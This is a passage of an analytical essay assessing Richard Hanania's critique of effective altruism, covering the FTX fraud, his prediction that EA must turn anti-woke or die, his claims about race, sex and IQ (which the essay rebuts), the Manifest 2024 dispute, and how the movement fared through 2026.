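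FTX had secretly let Alameda use its customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and the exchange went bankrupt within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December. *Former FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried was arrested* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) describes the jokes that followed. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

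Many people blamed Bankman-Fried's morality for the collapse of FTX. Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported the charge within days of the bankruptcy in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX* called him effective altruism's Frankenstein's monster, a man who had embraced its "hardcore ideals". The charge is plausible under a longtermist calculation. If spending $1 billion on preventing extinction saves a million people in expectation, then stealing $8 billion and spending it the same way could seem to save 8 million.

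The same way of thinking also encourages enormous gambles. Suppose a donor can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the average result by 2%, so a donor who thinks every extra dollar does the same amount of good should keep playing. After ten rounds the average is 22% higher, but the chance of having any money left is about one in 840. In 2022 Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a version of this bet in which the stake was the whole world.

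Bankman-Fried's spending doesn't fit the idea that he stole in order to give. According to Quartz, the FTX Foundation claimed by October 2022 to have given away $140 million, less than 2% of the missing deposits. FTX had promised more than that for naming rights in e-sports. Bankman-Fried had also borrowed $1 billion from Alameda for himself, according to press coverage listed in the notes of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He may have meant to give far more later, but his stated beliefs are a poor guide to his intentions. He had been one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors, but in February 2026 an X account in his name thanked Trump for welcoming crypto companies back to America (Beck, 2026). Fortune (2025) couldn't establish whether he had written an earlier set of posts that appeared in 2025.

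Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) takes a position between the two sides. It says that EA in practice is close to utilitarianism, so it is unsurprising that EA sometimes endorses "ends justify the means" reasoning. But it doubts that Bankman-Fried committed fraud to maximise utility, and it mentions Chappell's argument that a sensible utilitarian will keep to ordinary rules against lying and stealing, because breaking them nearly always ends badly. FTX's collapse hurt both its customers and the causes Bankman-Fried supported.

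The other main explanation is weak governance. A court filing after the bankruptcy described a "complete failure" of controls at FTX. Nobody independent of Bankman-Fried could stop him from moving customers' money to a firm he also owned. MacAskill discussed the scandal on Clearer Thinking in April 2024 and cited research which suggests that most fraudsters fail to see what they are doing as fraud, rather than weighing up the costs and benefits of a crime. If that is true of Bankman-Fried, an outside auditor with real power would have done more to prevent the fraud than a better moral theory.

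This explanation has stronger evidence because the missing controls are documented, whereas there is no record of his private reasoning. It also reflects badly on EA, which had let one man's fortune become a very large share of its expected funding. People in the movement knew that about half of Alameda's staff had once left at the same time. But experts with much more at stake missed the fraud too. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that top crypto traders failed to predict the collapse, even though they could have made fortunes by doing so.

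### Hanania and FTX

Web searches turn up no comment by Hanania on FTX or Bankman-Fried, though he may have made one on X or in a podcast. This is odd, because his main essay on EA, written only months after the collapse, was about what might destroy the movement. In it he discusses an old email of Bostrom's, a Time article about sexual harassment and a grantmaker's spending on criminal justice, but not the $8 billion missing from FTX.

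If utilitarian reasoning did contribute to the FTX fraud, that is a problem for Hanania, because he wants fewer subjects to be off limits to cost-benefit analysis, and most people think the rule against taking other people's money should be off limits. He could fairly reply that an honest calculation would have condemned the fraud. But Bankman-Fried would have been making that calculation himself, in secret and with billions of dollars at stake, and people in that position need a rule they won't reconsider. Hanania has since called pure utilitarianism "madness", but he objected to how much it would require people to give, not to what it might permit them to do.

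If weak governance caused the FTX collapse, his essay has little to offer. He criticises what EA's donors pay for but not the movement's dependence on so few of them. A few months after the collapse, the biggest scandal in EA's history, he told the movement that the real threat to its survival was identity politics.

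## Identity politics and the future of the movement

In *Why EA Will Be Anti-Woke or Die*, Hanania predicts that EA will either openly oppose progressive views on race and sex or dissolve into the Democratic coalition. He would regret the second outcome because he thinks the movement would lose the way of thinking that drew him to it.

### Why Hanania thinks EA has to choose

Hanania values EA because its members will apply cost-benefit analysis to almost anything. They still have some taboos, and since most of them are educated Westerners, he expects these to be the taboos of educated liberals. This mattered little while the movement was small, because new movements attract clever nonconformists, most of them men. But as EA gains prestige, more conventional people join and bring their taboos. They get upset when someone breaks one, and Hanania thinks few people can argue with a colleague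 in tears. He concludes that no middle position is stable, because a group that hasn't decided in advance to ignore such appeals will keep giving in to them.

The economist Tyler Cowen had made part of this argument in a talk in December 2022, saying that "demographics is destiny" and that EA's demographics are essentially those of the Democratic Party. He expected EA to become a branch of Democratic thinking that makes philanthropy a bit more global and effective. After he once told an EA group that many of them should be social conservatives, a woman whispered to him that she was one and asked him not to tell anyone.

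Her whisper is good evidence that EA has taboos, but it doesn't show that a middle position can't last. Hanania's example is a student who cries at a lecture and says the speaker's ideas put her in danger. He thinks the only real options are to mock her or to let her decide what the speaker may say. But the university could also be kind to her and let the lecture continue. He adds that every political or social movement is now either woke or anti-woke. The campaign to build more housing, which he likes, is a counterexample, since it has won new laws in both Democratic California and Republican Montana.

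### The evidence from early 2023

Hanania's first example is an email that Nick Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. Hanania says that no reasonable person would care whether Bostrom had used "a certain magic word". The word was a racial slur, but Bostrom had also written that Black people are more stupid than white people, and that he liked that sentence and thought it was true. Hanania leaves this claim out, which makes the many people who objected to it look sillier. Others in EA had the opposite complaint to Hanania's, that the community had refused to condemn Bostrom strongly enough, so the movement looks more divided than captured by identity politics.

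Hanania's second example is a Time article about sexual harassment in EA, based on interviews with more than 30 people. He points out that Time did not try to compare EA with other communities, which is a fair criticism of any claim that EA is unusually bad. But individual complaints can be true and serious even if harassment is just as common elsewhere. He also blames polyamory, the practice of openly having several partners, and says women who tried it came to regret it, but regretting a relationship is different from being harassed. He mocks the co-CEO of Open Philanthropy for calling the article a "painful read" and asking people to send more allegations, although collecting more reports is a sensible way to find out how common a problem is.

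Hanania's best example is Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, because he is probably right that they were a poor bet by EA's own standards. But Open Philanthropy was already moving away from the cause he cited as a sign of where EA was heading. In November 2021, more than a year before he wrote, it had spun off the programme as a separate organisation, Just Impact, though it still gave the new organisation $50 million.

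He also cites a letter by a group calling itself "Concerned EAs", which wanted more diversity, more peer-reviewed research and more deference to academic credentials. Hanania thinks these demands belong together because he believes credentials help women into leadership roles that they wouldn't win in open competition. But there are other reasons to want peer review. EA's case for bed nets depends on published trials, and experts might well improve amateur estimates of the risk from AI. The letter shows that some members wanted EA to change in the direction he feared, but it is weak evidence that EA will do so.

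### Claims about sex, race and IQ

Part of Hanania's argument depends on biological claims for which he cites no studies. He says that men will always hold a disproportionate share of leadership positions "for biological reasons". He claims that a free market in ideas puts Asian and white men on top because they are "simply better than everyone else". He also thinks that a movement that accepts evolutionary explanations of sex differences will soon face the question of group differences in IQ, and must then either stop reasoning or follow the argument to its "logical destination".

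Average test scores differ between racial groups in the United States, but that doesn't show that the cause is genetic. Suppose a farmer scatters seed from one bag over a rich field and a poor one. Genes may explain why some plants in each field grow taller than their neighbours, while the soil explains the whole difference between the fields. In the same way, IQ could be highly heritable within every group even if the gaps between groups came entirely from living conditions.

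Psychologists find average differences between the sexes, for example in physical aggression, and biology probably explains some of them. It is much harder to show that biology determines who leads. Hanania says that women will never make up a significant share of outstanding philosophers, though they can earn most bachelor's degrees. But American men earned most of those degrees until the early 1980s, and women's biology hasn't changed since.

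The moral objection doesn't depend on the science. Peter Singer has long argued that equality is a principle about how to treat people, not a claim that they all have the same abilities. A donor buying a bed net for a child in Congo has no reason to consider the child's IQ.

### The causes he likes and the causes he would add

Hanania praises EA's open inquiry and several of its practical projects. He calls it sensible to campaign for more housing and to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He expects even a tamed EA to promote these causes for a while, but he fears that the next generation will care most about releasing dangerous criminals and getting more women into science.

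Hanania wants EA to take up two subjects that he thinks it avoids for political reasons. One is falling birth rates, along with the tendency of people with higher IQs in much of the developed world to have fewer children. Birth rates are a reasonable subject for a movement concerned with the future, but the worry about IQ is much less convincing. Average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the 20th century, even though people with lower scores often had more children then too. Readers also have reason to ask what Hanania would do about the trend, since he once wrote as Hoste about sterilising people with low IQs and he doesn't say in the essay.

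Hanania's other subject is violent crime. He asks why society tolerates a small number of violent criminals who make parts of cities uninhabitable "instead of simply getting rid of them", by which he presumably means long prison sentences. Keeping someone in an American prison for a year costs tens of thousands of dollars, enough to save several lives by GiveWell's estimates. A charity would only have to pay for the campaign for longer sentences, so the cause might still be a good one. But Hanania gives no reason to think it is the best use of EA's money, which is the test he applied to criminal justice reform.

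### Replies on the EA Forum

An anonymous user posted long excerpts from the essay on the EA Forum and said it addressed the movement's most important question. Readers downvoted the post to a score of minus 22. Even one of its supporters called Hanania a "trollish edgelord", while agreeing that wokeness was an existential threat to EA and that most members were too frightened to challenge it.

The leader of a local EA group replied that anyone who tried to start a conversation there about "human biodiversity" would get an immediate and permanent ban. The phrase is a common euphemism for the belief in innate racial differences in intelligence. Another user answered that calling an idea toxic is the same as calling it taboo, so the leader's reply proved Hanania right. But the leader had weighed the consequences, arguing that one such conversation can permanently drive away many people the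 group wants to keep. Someone who accepts Hanania's definition of rationalism can weigh the harm of discussing a subject and decide not to discuss it.

But if every group avoids a subject for fear of losing members, nobody will find out when the unpopular view is right. One commenter gave the example of early 2020, when some people hesitated to warn about COVID-19 because the warnings might encourage racism against Chinese people. The commenter thought an EA inside the Democratic coalition would have been slower to see the danger. A critic answered that a few people on Twitter would have called the warnings racist and everyone else would have carried on, since Democrats disagree with one another all the time. Both may be right, since a grantmaker with its own money can ignore an insult on Twitter much more easily than a young employee worried about getting the next job.

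### Hanania at Manifest

The argument became more personal in June 2024, when Hanania was a featured guest at Manifest, a prediction-market festival in Berkeley. A Guardian article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, reported that EA and rationalist events at the same venue had brought start-up founders together with people linked to eugenics and scientific racism. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by an attendee, called this "truly lamentable journalism" and compared the weekend to a summer camp.

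In *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?*, Austin Chen (2024) explained that he had invited Hanania to Manifest because Hanania had supported prediction markets. Hanania had run a forecasting competition with Chen's company and written to a federal regulator in defence of Kalshi, a betting exchange. Chen found some of his tweets "quite distasteful" but thought there was more to him than provocation. He estimated that only 15–25% of attendees considered themselves effective altruists, and said that no EA funder had sponsored the event.

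The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that he stayed away from Manifest because of guests like Hanania. He cited a tweet that he read as calling Black people animals, which Hanania had posted after the arrest of Daniel Penny, who had killed Jordan Neely, a homeless Black man, on the New York subway. A commenter on *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024), the EA Forum's copy of Chen's post, asked Hanania what he had meant. Hanania answered that "these people" referred to criminals and those who make excuses for them, and that he had tweeted without thinking. That reading is possible, but another commenter found it hard to believe given Hanania's history. Wildeford had also accused Hanania of thinking that using they/them pronouns is worse than genocide, but withdrew this when others pointed out that Hanania calls his own priorities "deranged" in his essay on the subject.

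The blogger TracingWoodgrains defended the invitation, arguing that Hanania brings ideas such as animal welfare, surrogacy and open borders to right-wing readers who would otherwise seldom hear them defended. Isa, a Black attendee, almost didn't come because of Hanania. At the event, Isa walked past someone asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". Isa still had a good time, but thought it completely reasonable for other Black people to stay away.

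In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, a pseudonymous attendee counted eight guests with an interest in eugenics or racial differences across Manifest and a related event, and proposed that EA keep more distance from rationalism. In the discussion that followed, one commenter distinguished controversial beliefs from beliefs that exclude people, arguing that an opponent of nuclear power can debate a supporter as an equal, but that it is much harder to debate someone who thinks your race makes you less intelligent. Another replied that every belief puts somebody off, and that guests who demand a speaker's removal are exercising a "heckler's veto". The first commenter's distinction is useful even if it is imprecise, because it gives organisers a reason to turn down a few speakers without banning every unpopular opinion.

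The two sides received similar scores on a mirror of the EA Forum, with 175 for Wildeford's refusal to attend and 168 for TracingWoodgrains's defence of Hanania. Isa's comment, which sympathised with both sides, scored 283. A commenter on *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* wanted Hanania "nowhere near EA", but sixteen months after Hanania's essay neither side had driven the other out.

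### The prediction after nearly four years

EA has not become anti-woke. Forlini reports that 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey. Members were also 69% male and 75% white, so demands for diversity do not appear to have transformed the membership.

The evidence that Democrats have absorbed EA is also weak. EA's money goes mainly to global health, animals and AI, not to the causes that Hanania expected the next generation to prefer. EA has also funded some of the work he called sensible. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, described it as the first big funder of the movement to build more housing. Left-wing writers remain hostile. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, and Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement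 to justify hoarding wealth. Futrelle (2026), in The Nation's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, described the movement's excesses as far worse than AI doomerism. Such magazines often attack mainstream Democrats too, so their hostility doesn't prove that EA is independent of the party, but one would expect them to be friendlier to a movement that had given in to the left.

EA has so far taken neither of the paths Hanania described. He could reply that he was talking about the next generation and gave no date. The pressure he feared has also eased, partly because the Trump administration abolished federal diversity programmes in 2025. EA might have given in if that pressure had kept growing. But he said a middle position couldn't last, and EA's has lasted almost four years, through a bitter argument about Hanania himself.

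### Siding with the right

Hanania advised EA to side explicitly with the opponents of wokeness and try to restrain their worst impulses. He argued that Republicans, as the less educated party, would be easier to take over, and that the right has few gatekeepers to keep newcomers out. He admitted that the lack of gatekeepers had mostly helped cranks so far, and that many effective altruists would lose friends if they followed his advice. He said they could still disagree with Republicans about abortion and global warming.

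His own career is a fair test of this advice. Saul notes in *My interview with a Trump voter who regrets his choice* that Hanania contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, that JD Vance called him a friend, and that Elon Musk promoted his posts. Few effective altruists could hope for better connections, yet by 2025 Hanania regretted his vote. He later argued against populism on the grounds that rejecting expertise empowers bad leaders. That argument is a serious problem for his earlier advice, which presented the right's lack of education and gatekeepers as an opportunity. If EA had followed that advice, it would have been allied with the politicians who dismantled USAID.

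His break with Trump doesn't undermine the rest of his advice. EA can protect members with unpopular opinions without joining a political side. The movement would be better off if the woman who spoke to Cowen hadn't felt she had to whisper.

Republican friends would also have helped EA in September 2026, when senior figures in the Trump administration turned on it (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A White House memo accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", according to Singer (2026) in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. That charge would also apply to Hanania's $1,000 donation. In December, the conservative site Townhall published another attack, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026). The members' left-wing politics made EA an easier target, but the quarrel was mainly about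 whether to regulate AI. If EA had renounced wokeness in 2023 but still wanted AI companies to slow down, it would probably have ended up in the same fight.
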